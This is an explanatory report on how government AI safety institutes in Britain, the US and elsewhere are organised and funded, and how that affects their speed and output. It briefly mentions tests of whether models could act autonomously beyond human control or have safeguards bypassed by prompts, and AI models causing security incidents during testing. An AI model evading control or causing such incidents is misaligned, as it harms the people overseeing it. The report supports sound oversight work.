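# How the organisational design of government AI safety institutes affects their speed and output

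## What government AI safety institutes do and how they are organised

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom set up the first one in 2023, and the United States and Japan soon followed. An international network of these bodies now has ten members, including the European Union. Their official names vary, and several have dropped the word "safety", but their job has stayed fairly constant. They hire people who understand the technology, get access to the most capable general-purpose models (called frontier models), find out what those models can do, and report the findings to ministers, officials and developers.

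Governments wanted such bodies because AI had caught them off guard. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that presented Britain's institute to Parliament, the minister for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) likened the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik. The institute's mission, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Timing matters to that mission because a finding about a model is most useful before the developer releases it, somewhat less useful afterwards, and of little use once a stronger model has replaced it. Whether findings arrive in time depends partly on how good the staff are, and partly on organisational matters such as which department the institute belongs to, who has to approve a hire or a contract, and who signs off a publication.

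### Tests, standards and cooperation

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) examined seven jurisdictions and identified the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". In 2024 these three were government bodies with technical staff, a mandate limited almost entirely to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. The study groups their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations forming part of all three.

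An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment test is one that takes place before the public can use the model. By May 2024 the UK institute was testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could bypass their safeguards with prompts. In 2026 the UK body, now called the AI Security Institute, reported that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

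Some of the research is less tied to any single model. The UK institute wrote a testing framework, Inspect, and released it as open source. It has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. It funds outside researchers as well.

Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing standards from setting them. Developing a standard means working out good practice and writing it down as a guideline, while setting one means turning the guideline into something others must act on, often with enforcement. Most institutes only develop standards. The US centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued draft guidelines in July 2024 on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. The British institute left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. Standards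 organisations are slow because they have to be inclusive and transparent, and Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes would mainly contribute expertise, money and a faster pace. They also caution that standards have large consequences and that the bodies now helping to write them are very new, which seems right.

Institutes cooperate through agreements with developers, agreements with each other, and the series of international summits that began in 2023. In June 2024, for example, Anthropic gave the UK institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a safety evaluation before release, and the US centre also received the results.

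Most institutes cannot license a model, ban it or fine its maker. The UK institute is not a regulator and does not make government policy, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted when the institute was new. techUK (2024), a technology trade association, said the institute's tests give early warning of harm but do not label a model "safe" or "unsafe". The developer still decides whether to release the model. The US centre works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The exception is the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act.

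Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' lack of powers has mostly helped them, because bodies that impose no penalties and allocate no budgets need fewer procedures, attract less political fighting, and can stay small. They also think that being part of government still gives an institute some leverage, since a company that refuses access risks stricter rules later. They present this as likely but give no example of a company that granted access for that reason. They also note the counter-argument, citing press reports that companies had failed to cooperate with the UK institute, which the institute denied. By October 2026 the question had become more pressing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as on "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

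### Foundings and changes of name

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the institute to a parliamentary committee as a more permanent structure for the same body. It launched on 2 November, during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By then, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the taskforce had spent four months building a team that could evaluate frontier models. The institute therefore already had staff and money when it launched, six months after the taskforce was announced, so anyone timing its early work has to decide which of these dates to count from.

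The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute that same month, and Japan established one in February 2024. The EU launched its AI Office that spring. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and on 21 November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists as priorities research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It commits members to little, and they share results only "as appropriate".

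The institutes and their international network began changing their names in 2025. In February, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Within two weeks, news agencies were calling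 the US centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre's 2026 renaming seems to have changed very little, since its current list of tasks is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 renaming, however, came with a different mandate. Before it, the centre's three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support institutions and coordination around AI safety. Afterwards, the US Department of Commerce asked it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to assess the AI systems of adversaries, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

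The 2024 study, which Araujo and colleagues warned was a snapshot, is therefore partly out of date. It was right that evaluations are central to the institutes' work, and the British and American bodies still have no regulatory powers. But "safety-focused" describes the US centre less well than it did. One complaint recorded in the study was that the institutes were too specialised and might neglect national competitiveness, which is now part of the US centre's remit. The two bodies also differ more in size and openness than they did. The UK institute had dozens of researchers in 2024 and, now called the AI Security Institute, reports more than 100 technical staff. The US centre has lost staff and, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), has stopped publishing its research.

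### Five organisational forms

The institutes also differ in where governments put them, and five arrangements cover most of the cases.

| Form | Example | Where it sits | How it began | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New unit in a ministry | UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the Cabinet Office by late 2026 | As a taskforce, April 2023 | Tests before and after release, safety research, grants |
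| New centre inside an older agency | US centre | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce | Announced November 2023 | Tests, guidelines, help with voluntary standards |
| Existing body given the role | Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Set up in 2022, took on the institute's role in May 2024 | Testing, safe model design, checks on AI-made content |
| Federated institute | France | A computer science institute (Inria) and a metrology laboratory (LNE) | As an AI evaluation centre, 2024 | New evaluations, shared test infrastructure |
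| Office of a regulator | EU AI Office | The European Commission's directorate for digital policy | Launched May 2024 | Codes of practice, enforcement of the AI Act, model evaluations |

A federated institute divides its work among several existing organisations, with light coordination. By 2026, France was contributing to the network through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA).

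It is debatable whether the EU AI Office belongs in the table. CFG's September 2024 think-tank brief, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, calls it an outlier. The office has the broadest remit of the institutes and is the only one with regulatory powers, and the Commission gave it a safety institute's duties after designing it for another purpose. The brief suggests that the EU might do better to leave risk assessment to a separate, more scientific body. Araujo and colleagues also distinguish the office from the first wave, but note that it has an AI safety unit, regards model evaluations as a core activity and represents the EU among the institutes. This report counts it as an institute because it does an institute's work, though its legal duties may explain its speed better than its organisational design does.

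"New" and "embedded" are the ends of a scale, and no actual institute sits at either end. A completely new institute would have its own leadership and full delegated authority, meaning permission to hire, spend, sign agreements or publish without seeking higher approval each time. A completely embedded one would be a team that inherits every rule, budget line and approval step of an older agency.

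The UK institute has belonged to a ministry from the start, although it is usually cited as the example of a new unit and describes itself as "like a startup in the government". In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) introduced itself as part of the science department, and its website still calls it a directorate, which is an ordinary civil-service unit. Its leaders, however, had unusual freedom to make their own decisions. The US centre is usually cited as the example of an embedded body, but it was also new. NIST had nothing like it before November 2023, and the centre recruited outsiders such as Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback. It was not a separate organisation, though, and when the Commerce Department rewrote its mandate in 2025, it made clear that the centre would stay within NIST.

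An institute's position on this scale can change without a formal reorganisation. The US centre has had no permanent director for much of 2026, and the head of NIST, its parent body, is also its acting director, which ties it more closely to NIST. Meanwhile, the White House has been drawing it away from NIST. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

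The UK institute has shifted too. Prime Minister Andy Burnham reorganised the centre of government in July 2026, and by November the government's own page for the AI Security Institute placed it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute's website had not caught up and still named the science department. (Burnham's AI Taskforce, which Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that July, is a separate body from the taskforce of 2023.)

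Institutes built from scratch have, at best, a rough tendency to move faster than those that grew out of existing bodies. CFG thought that the new ones appeared faster, but its brief classes the American and Japanese institutes as built from scratch and also as slower than the British one. Singapore reused an existing body, yet it had already red-teamed a frontier model (tried to provoke harmful behaviour from it) when the EU AI Office, which also grew out of older structures, had little comparable to show. There are only half a dozen cases, and money and political backing varied along with the form. The UK institute was new, well funded compared with the others, and favoured by the prime minister of the day, so the comparison does not show which of these factors explains its speed.

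### Measuring speed, output and influence

Speed here means two things that can be checked separately. Set-up time is how long a new institute takes to get going, measured from the date of the first public announcement to the dates of the first specialist hired, the first test and the first publication. Turnaround time runs from a starting event, such as access to a model, to a usable product, such as a finding sent to the developer. An institute might be slow to set up but quick once it is running, or the reverse.

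The public record of the start-up phase is decent, at least for the UK and the US. The dates below come from the 2024 study, the CFG brief and the AI Safety Institute's third progress report. The time since the first announcement is in brackets.

| Milestone | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| First public announcement | 24 April 2023 | November 2023 |
| Leader in post | 18 June 2023 (8 weeks) | 2 February 2024 (about 3 months) |
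| First senior researchers named | By 7 September 2023 (at most 4½ months) | 16 April 2024 (about 5½ months) |
| First publication | 7 September 2023, a progress report (4½ months) | May 2024, a strategic vision (about 6½ months) |
| First pre-deployment test | By 5 February 2024 (at most 9½ months) | No date public by October 2024 |
| First substantial test results published | 20 May 2024 (13 months) | None by October 2024 |

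The early gap between the two institutes is smaller than their reputations suggest. Up to the first publication, the US centre was a month or two behind, with a tenth of the money or less. The gap widened at the testing stage, when the British institute had published results and the American one had plans, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and some signs of work under way. This comparison is less precise than the numbers make it look, because a progress report about hiring is much less substantial than a set of test results, and the US centre started half a year later and could copy the British example.

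How fast an institute appears also depends on the starting date. CFG counts from the day each institution announced its senior leadership. By that measure, the UK institute took 81 days to publish its first progress report, the US centre took 74 days to hire Christiano, and the EU AI Office had gone more than 104 days without a chief scientist or a head for its AI safety unit. But this leaves out the time it took to find a leader, and CFG estimates that counting from funding and announcement puts the EU office further behind the other two. In early 2024 the UK institute said it had been in operation for almost eight months, which also starts the count in June. It looks faster still if the count starts at the Bletchley launch. The first public announcement is the preferable starting date because it is the hardest to manipulate and the least flattering to the institutes.

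Turnaround time per model is much harder to observe. It is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can start testing on the day of release. For example, a NIST news item on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives both the release date, 16 June 2026, and the date the US centre completed its assessment, so a reader can work out the interval. For a closed model, turnaround should be measured from when the developer grants access to when it receives the findings, but developers and institutes seldom publish either date. The report's publication date is a poor substitute, since the report may come out weeks after the developer has read the findings and acted on them.

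An institute's output consists of evaluations, guidance, tools, research, briefings and trained staff. Counting publications gives a rough measure of it, but a blog post counts the same as a year-long study. A larger problem is that much of the output never becomes public. Institutes withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and nobody outside government can count the briefings that ministers receive. The US centre, for example, stopped publishing reports on models in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A count of publications can't show whether the centre had stopped testing or was testing as much as before and reporting only to the government.

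Joint products at least have clear completion dates. The network finished its first best-practice guidance around a 2026 meeting in Seoul, more than a year and a half after its founding, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That may not be slow for a document that institutes from ten jurisdictions had to agree on, but developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

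Headline budgets and staff numbers are public, but institutes' own pages go out of date, so dated documents are safer sources. For example, the UK institute's page about itself has continued to list Adam Beaumont as interim director, although de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors in November.

Influence is the hardest of the three to assess, because it means a change in what a developer, minister, agency or standards body does that someone can trace to an institute's work, and tracing is difficult. The UK institute writes that its close work with AI companies lets it support their safety-related decisions. This may well be true, but it is the institute's own account. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, and that being first had mattered less. Speed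 may therefore bring less influence than some people assume, though CFG labels this evidence anecdotal.

The influence of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023, is better documented. Japan later aligned its AI guidelines for business with the framework, and a public document maps one onto the other, so outsiders can see both the work and the change it led to. But NIST, which has a long record in standards, published the framework before the US centre was created within it, so the credit belongs to NIST rather than the centre.

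INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to decide before testing which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. If an institute wrote this down beforehand and later released it, outsiders could compare it with what the developer or minister then did.

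## How the parent body sets the pace of decisions

Before an institute can sign an agreement for access to a new model, a staff member has to propose it, lawyers have to read it, an official has to confirm that the institute may take on the cost and liability, and someone with enough authority has to sign. Talks with the developer also take time, but the parent body largely determines how many people have to agree, how senior they are, and how long each of them takes.

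Institutes rarely publish the paperwork behind such an agreement. The best-documented attempt by a government to reduce that paperwork was for vaccines, and Britain later copied the approach for AI.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce chose and bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, became its chair that May on conditions that included a direct reporting line to the prime minister, a place in the business department with rapid decision-making, and a dedicated budget. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025), submitted to the UK's pandemic inquiry, describes how a contract moved through government. A team of industry experts shortlisted the vaccines, the taskforce outlined a deal with the company, and a negotiator seconded from elsewhere in government worked out the legal terms. Meanwhile, the taskforce's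 director general, Nick Elliott, prepared a business case on the standard Whitehall template, which often ran to more than 100 pages and had no section for the science. Elliott took it to the department's permanent secretary, the official who answers for its spending, and then to a panel of four ministers, who alone could commit public money.

The government kept the usual approval steps for the taskforce but made them faster. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the Treasury raised the business department's limit for a single investment from £70 million to £150 million, and the Cabinet Office raised the department's limit for commercial purchases from £10 million to £50 million. Proposals above £150 million still went to the department's existing investment committee, which now took seven to nine days to decide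 instead of four weeks. They then went to a panel made up of the business secretary, the health secretary, a Treasury minister and a Cabinet Office minister, so four departments that might have objected one after another had to decide in the same meeting. By 8 December 2020 the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

The longest wait was for the overall budget. The taskforce estimated in early June that it would need about £5 billion. Both Bingham and the auditors date the Treasury's approval to September, although the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) puts it in July. Bingham thought the approval took too long but says the delay did no harm, because the taskforce already had authority to proceed and needed formal consent only for binding commitments. The auditors' dates support this, since the government signed the AstraZeneca contract in August,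 before the September approval. Letting the taskforce keep working while it waited probably saved more time than a faster approval would have.

Being separate also had costs. Public Health England, which had long experience of running vaccination programmes, complained that people with such experience were not always represented on the taskforce's senior boards, and it got a regular senior seat only in September. Bingham, for her part, complained of twice-weekly spreadsheets for the Cabinet Office and of an audit that began in August and absorbed a good deal of her team's time. (The auditors in question were the National Audit Office, so the two main accounts of the taskforce come from parties to a quarrel.)

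*The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, by the think tank British Progress, attributes the vaccine taskforce's success to clear, measurable aims, a ring-fenced budget, fast ministerial approval and a high appetite for risk. An AI body can copy the last three more easily than the first, because it has no equivalent of counting doses. It also can't recreate the conditions of the pandemic, when every minister involved urgently wanted the same thing. There is also a selection effect, because units with the same powers but worse luck do not become models. The government chose this taskforce as a model because its vaccines had worked, which depended a great deal on the companies' science.

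### The British chain of command in 2023

In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (June 2023), the UK government promised a body with the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. It had committed the initial £100 million in April, before it named a chair. Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) or safety tools for them.

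Because Hogarth did not know how Whitehall worked, the taskforce brought in Ollie Ilott as director. Ilott had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth thanked the prime minister for releasing Ilott and admitted to "still learning how to speak 'civil service'". The division of labour resembled the one between Bingham and Elliott, pairing an outsider who knew the industry with an insider who knew the government's procedures and whom to contact.

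A background note in the same progress report qualifies the promise of delegated authority, saying that the taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The science department's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, the department's ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the normal Treasury controls applied to its spending. Neither the announcement nor the progress report gives a figure for what Hogarth or Ilott could approve alone, whereas the auditors could give exact figures for the Vaccine Taskforce's new limits. The government may have granted similar exemptions without publishing them. But much of the taskforce's authority was probably informal. An official who delayed its paperwork knew that the chair could raise the matter with the prime minister, and that the director had recently worked down the corridor from him.

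The taskforce's closeness to the prime minister helped it secure promises of access to models. Sunak's government obtained a commitment from leading AI companies to give the taskforce early or priority access, and had announced this by the time Hogarth was appointed, eight weeks after the taskforce was first announced. The request came from the top of government, and officials worked out the details afterwards. By September the taskforce had also announced partnerships with four outside organisations, including the evaluation group ARC Evals and the security firm Trail of Bits.

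The details took much longer. The institute first tested an unreleased model up to seven and a half months after the companies made their promise. The new team had to hire testers, write tests and agree practical terms, and a prime minister can do little to speed up that work. Hogarth confirmed in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that there was also some internal bureaucracy, but he gave no details and left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

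### What NIST brings and what it imposes

The US centre was set up inside NIST, an agency founded in 1901 that describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards (NIST, 2026). Its staff have spent decades developing measurements that competing companies will accept. NIST does not regulate those companies and cannot fine them, which makes it easier for a developer to approve giving its scientists an unreleased model or a list of the model's weaknesses.

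NIST also has a legal instrument ready for such dealings. Since 1986, federal laboratories have been able to sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. Both sides may contribute resources such as staff and equipment, but only the company may contribute money, and the law protects its trade secrets from disclosure. NIST used this existing type of agreement for the companies and universities that joined the consortium it built around its new AI institute.

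The centre's parent body links it to the rest of government. When the Department of Commerce renamed the centre in 2025, it expected the centre to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the bureau that runs export controls, and to coordinate evaluations with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. These links give the centre access to classified expertise on subjects such as biological weapons, but each one also adds another party to consult.

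A significant proposal from the centre's director goes to the director of NIST, who is also an under secretary of commerce, and may then go to the commerce secretary's office. When the head of NIST is also the centre's acting director, there is one fewer approval step, but the decision still rests with someone who has a whole agency to run. Federal procurement rules generally require open competition for larger contracts, and federal personnel rules govern job grades and pay. Lawmakers evidently see the personnel rules as an obstacle, because the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would exempt up to 15 of the centre's experts from them. It would also have the centre's publications follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable.

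The department also controls the centre's public communications. In May 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

NIST consults out of culture more than because of a formal rule. Its standards are voluntary, so they work only if companies adopt them, and companies are more likely to adopt standards they have had a chance to criticise. The centre has kept the habit. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much AI adds to what people could do without it, and asked for public comments (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). A comment period is a sensible use of time for a document meant to last several years, but a poor way to decide whether a model due out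 next month is dangerous. A body that does both kinds of work needs a faster process for the urgent decisions.

NIST's procedures may account for some of the difference in how quickly the American centre and the British body gained access to models, but the dates do not show how much. The American centre signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, about ten months after its first announcement and more than six months after its director started. The British promise of access took eight weeks, but a company can make a promise to a prime minister much faster than its lawyers can settle an agreement. The British body's first test also came up to nine and a half months after its first announcement. The American centre had far less money, too, and no summit in its own capital to work towards.

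Other organisational forms have delays at different points. An existing body that takes on the role, as Singapore's did, already has lawyers, a bank account and people authorised to sign agreements. A federated institute may have no legal personality of its own, as with France's INESIA, so one member has to sign and the others have to accept its terms. The EU AI Office works under the European Commission's rules on staff and spending, but it can require access to models covered by the AI Act instead of negotiating for it. Its delays are more likely to come from legal challenges, which a company has no need to bring against a request.

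### Three theories of new and old organisations

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations fail more often than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. Members of a new organisation have to learn roles that nobody has performed before, work with strangers, and build relationships with outsiders from nothing. Hudson's *Liability of Newness* quotes Stinchcombe as writing that inventing roles has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency". Later researchers broadly agree that an organisation's risk of dying declines in the long run, but they still dispute what happens during the founding period, which matters most here.

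On this theory, a new unit should start more slowly than a team inside an old agency. The British and American cases contradict it less than they first appear to. The US centre had to invent much the same roles as the British taskforce, since NIST had never employed people to probe a frontier model for dangerous abilities. NIST could provide a payroll and a contract template, but these solve only the familiar part of the problem. The British taskforce reduced its own liability of newness by taking Ilott from Downing Street, computing help from the prime minister's data science team, and testing experience from outside partners. The difficulties Stinchcombe described seem real in both cases, but the form of organisation explains less about them than the theory might suggest.

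In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared American departments between 1862 and 1928 to explain why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won real independence from politicians while the Interior Department did not. He argued that officials in the first two built up unusual ability and a reputation for it among many groups, until overruling them became politically damaging. A founding document can't confer this kind of autonomy, so a young body can move fast only while a powerful patron lends it authority, and an offshoot of a respected agency ought to have an advantage.

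The first half of that prediction fits Britain well. The taskforce had no reputation in June 2023 and relied on Sunak's. It has since outlasted his premiership, and by 2026 it had some reputation of its own. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their leading models credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none.

The second half fits badly. NIST has one of the best technical reputations in Washington, yet the White House removed the centre's new director in April 2026, and the administration halted the centre's reports on models in June. Carpenter might reply that NIST earned its reputation for measurement and standards, and that a reputation for one task does not transfer to another. Or perhaps no reputation protects an agency once the president's closest advisers take an interest in its subject. The British institute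 has not faced a government that distrusted it as much, so its record does not settle the matter.

A third body of research concerns agencies at arm's length from ministries. Distance is usually expected to give specialists control of their own hiring, spending and publications, but to slow the start, since someone has to write a charter and appoint a board. The Institute for Government's *Licence to lead*, which draws lessons from the pandemic, concludes that success in the next crisis will depend on credible specialist organisations with the authority to lead in their own fields, and warns against "crude central control". However, Martino Maggetti's 2007 study of European regulators found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

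Neither institute is a good test of the theory, because neither has ever been at arm's length from ministers. The British institute probably owed much of its early speed to its closeness to a prime minister, which is nearly the opposite of the arm's-length model. The argument for that model is stronger on stability, since ministers in both countries renamed and redirected their institutes without asking the legislature.

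### The case for embedding

Defenders of housing the American centre inside NIST can point to its survival. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that it had narrowly escaped major cuts early in the second Trump administration, and that both Republicans and Democrats had regarded its work under Biden as important. When the institute was renamed, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its "core mission". A free-standing office that Biden had created for AI safety would have been an easier target than a small team inside a respected laboratory. NIST's credibility with industry and its existing facilities also support the arrangement.

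The centre stayed within NIST but lost much, including staff, its original mandate and its freedom to publish. The British institute also survived a change of government, with more money and without a parent like NIST, so embedding can't be the only route to continuity. A new unit can also borrow infrastructure. The British taskforce sat in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants and used their services from the start. Embedding looks most valuable for work that depends on slow agreement, such as standards, and least valuable where a developer's release date sets the timetable.

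### Proposals to move the US centre

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would also have the centre license the private organisations that audit AI developers. The two changes fit together, because licensing is close to regulation and could damage the neutrality that makes companies willing to talk to NIST.

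The House Science Committee advanced a narrower bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This bill would leave the centre where it is. Under the committee's text, the commerce secretary "may" conduct a study, and the options listed are all within the Commerce Department. That is weaker than Transformer's description of the bill as calling for a study of a move.

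Two people familiar with the committee's discussions told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered the departments of Energy, War or State as a home for the institute. These lawmakers worried that Commerce's role of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding fault in a leading American product. Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, War has expertise in military uses, and State has expertise in diplomacy. But each would bring its own clearance rules and priorities, and a home in a military department could make foreign partners and some developers more guarded. A move would also take months of a small staff's time.

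The White House has pushed for a different approach. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the planned transfer of three of the centre's senior officials. Supporters of closer ties with the White House told the Associated Press that such ties could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, while critics feared for its independence, ABC News reported.

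The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead proposes a new laboratory alongside the US centre. Commerce would sponsor it as a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside contractor runs for the government on long-term funding. The premise is that no existing federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth, though the proposal treats the US centre as a base of expertise. The laboratory could hire and buy more freely than NIST, but Commerce would first have to set it up, and it would face the full liability of newness.

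NIST may not be the bottleneck. When the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the model in question days beforehand, and its leader reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the findings had little effect because the decision depended on a contest among presidential advisers and cabinet members. Faster procurement would not have changed that. One provision of the committee's bill addresses this problem more directly. It would give the centre's director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council while remaining at NIST.

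## How institutes are funded and what the money buys

Ministers fund the UK institute through multi-year spending plans, while the US centre depends mainly on a yearly decision by Congress. The UK institute's budget is also five to nine times as large, depending on the figures used. Funding, rather than organisational design, could therefore explain why the UK institute has tested and published more.

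### Multi-year plans in Britain

The Foundation Model Taskforce began with £100 million, so it could start recruiting without first arguing for a budget. The institute that succeeded it has planned funding until 2030. In June 2025, the Treasury's Spending Review set departments' budgets for several years. The science department's share included £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly amounts: £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30.

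The department says this money will "maintain current operations", which looks optimistic because the budget falls by 9% after the first year and then stays flat while salaries and prices rise. Even so, a director who expects £60 million a year for four years can offer permanent posts, reserve computing capacity and begin research that will take longer than a year.

That certainty has limits, because DSIT calls the figures a guide and says it may move money between years or cut back work that is not delivering. DSIT adds in its 2026/27 spending memorandum that ministers can redeploy underspends during the year, so an institute that hires more slowly than planned may lose the unspent money. Parliament must also approve the department's budget every year, but a government with a majority can normally count on winning that vote.

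Ministers can also add money quickly. In October 2026, after AI models had caused security incidents during testing, the government promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury announced only a single total, but spreading it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

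Some of the institute's money goes to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project. However, the institute may have more computing power available than its budget suggests. The 2025 Spending Review also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing capacity for AI, and any work the institute runs on those machines may not appear in its own accounts.

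### Yearly appropriations in the United States

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American centre in the fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) explains that Congress then extended the old budget for 2025 instead of passing a new one. For 2026 it again provided up to $10 million for the centre. The statement accompanying the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST, the centre's parent body, "no less than" $55 million for its AI research as a whole but "up to" $10 million for the centre. NIST could therefore spend less on the centre without departing from the text.

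The centre has also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances updates to government computer systems. The loan, announced in July 2024, was for evaluation tools and tests. It was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year. Agencies usually must repay such loans in full over five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of the money and repaid 20%. Egan and colleagues say it is unclear which account the repayments come from, and that they could come from the centre's regular $10 million budget. In that case the loan would cost the centre about $2 million a year, a fifth of that budget.

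Yearly funding makes planning harder. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. If it doesn't pass one, agencies have to stop much of their work. A manager who wants to hire ten people for a new testing team has to guess whether there will be money to pay them next year. Buying computing power involves the same uncertainty, because the long contracts that bring lower prices depend on money that Congress has not yet approved.

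NIST can keep some of its unspent money at the end of the year, though. It carried $81 million of its main research budget from 2025 into 2026, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It had also committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million Congress gave it for AI in 2025, and its 81 AI posts provided the staff time of 67 full-time employees. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, of which the centre is a small part, and the government-wide hiring freeze of 2025 probably explains some of the shortfall. But they show that a larger appropriation would not have led to more staff straight away.

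### Comparing the two budgets

Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding of the US centre, while the Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both can be right, because they seem to use different figures for each country. At the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, about $1.34 to the pound, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times an American budget of $15 million that includes the loan. The later British figure of £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the $10 million that Congress provides. These pairings are a reconstruction, but they closely match the reported ratios.

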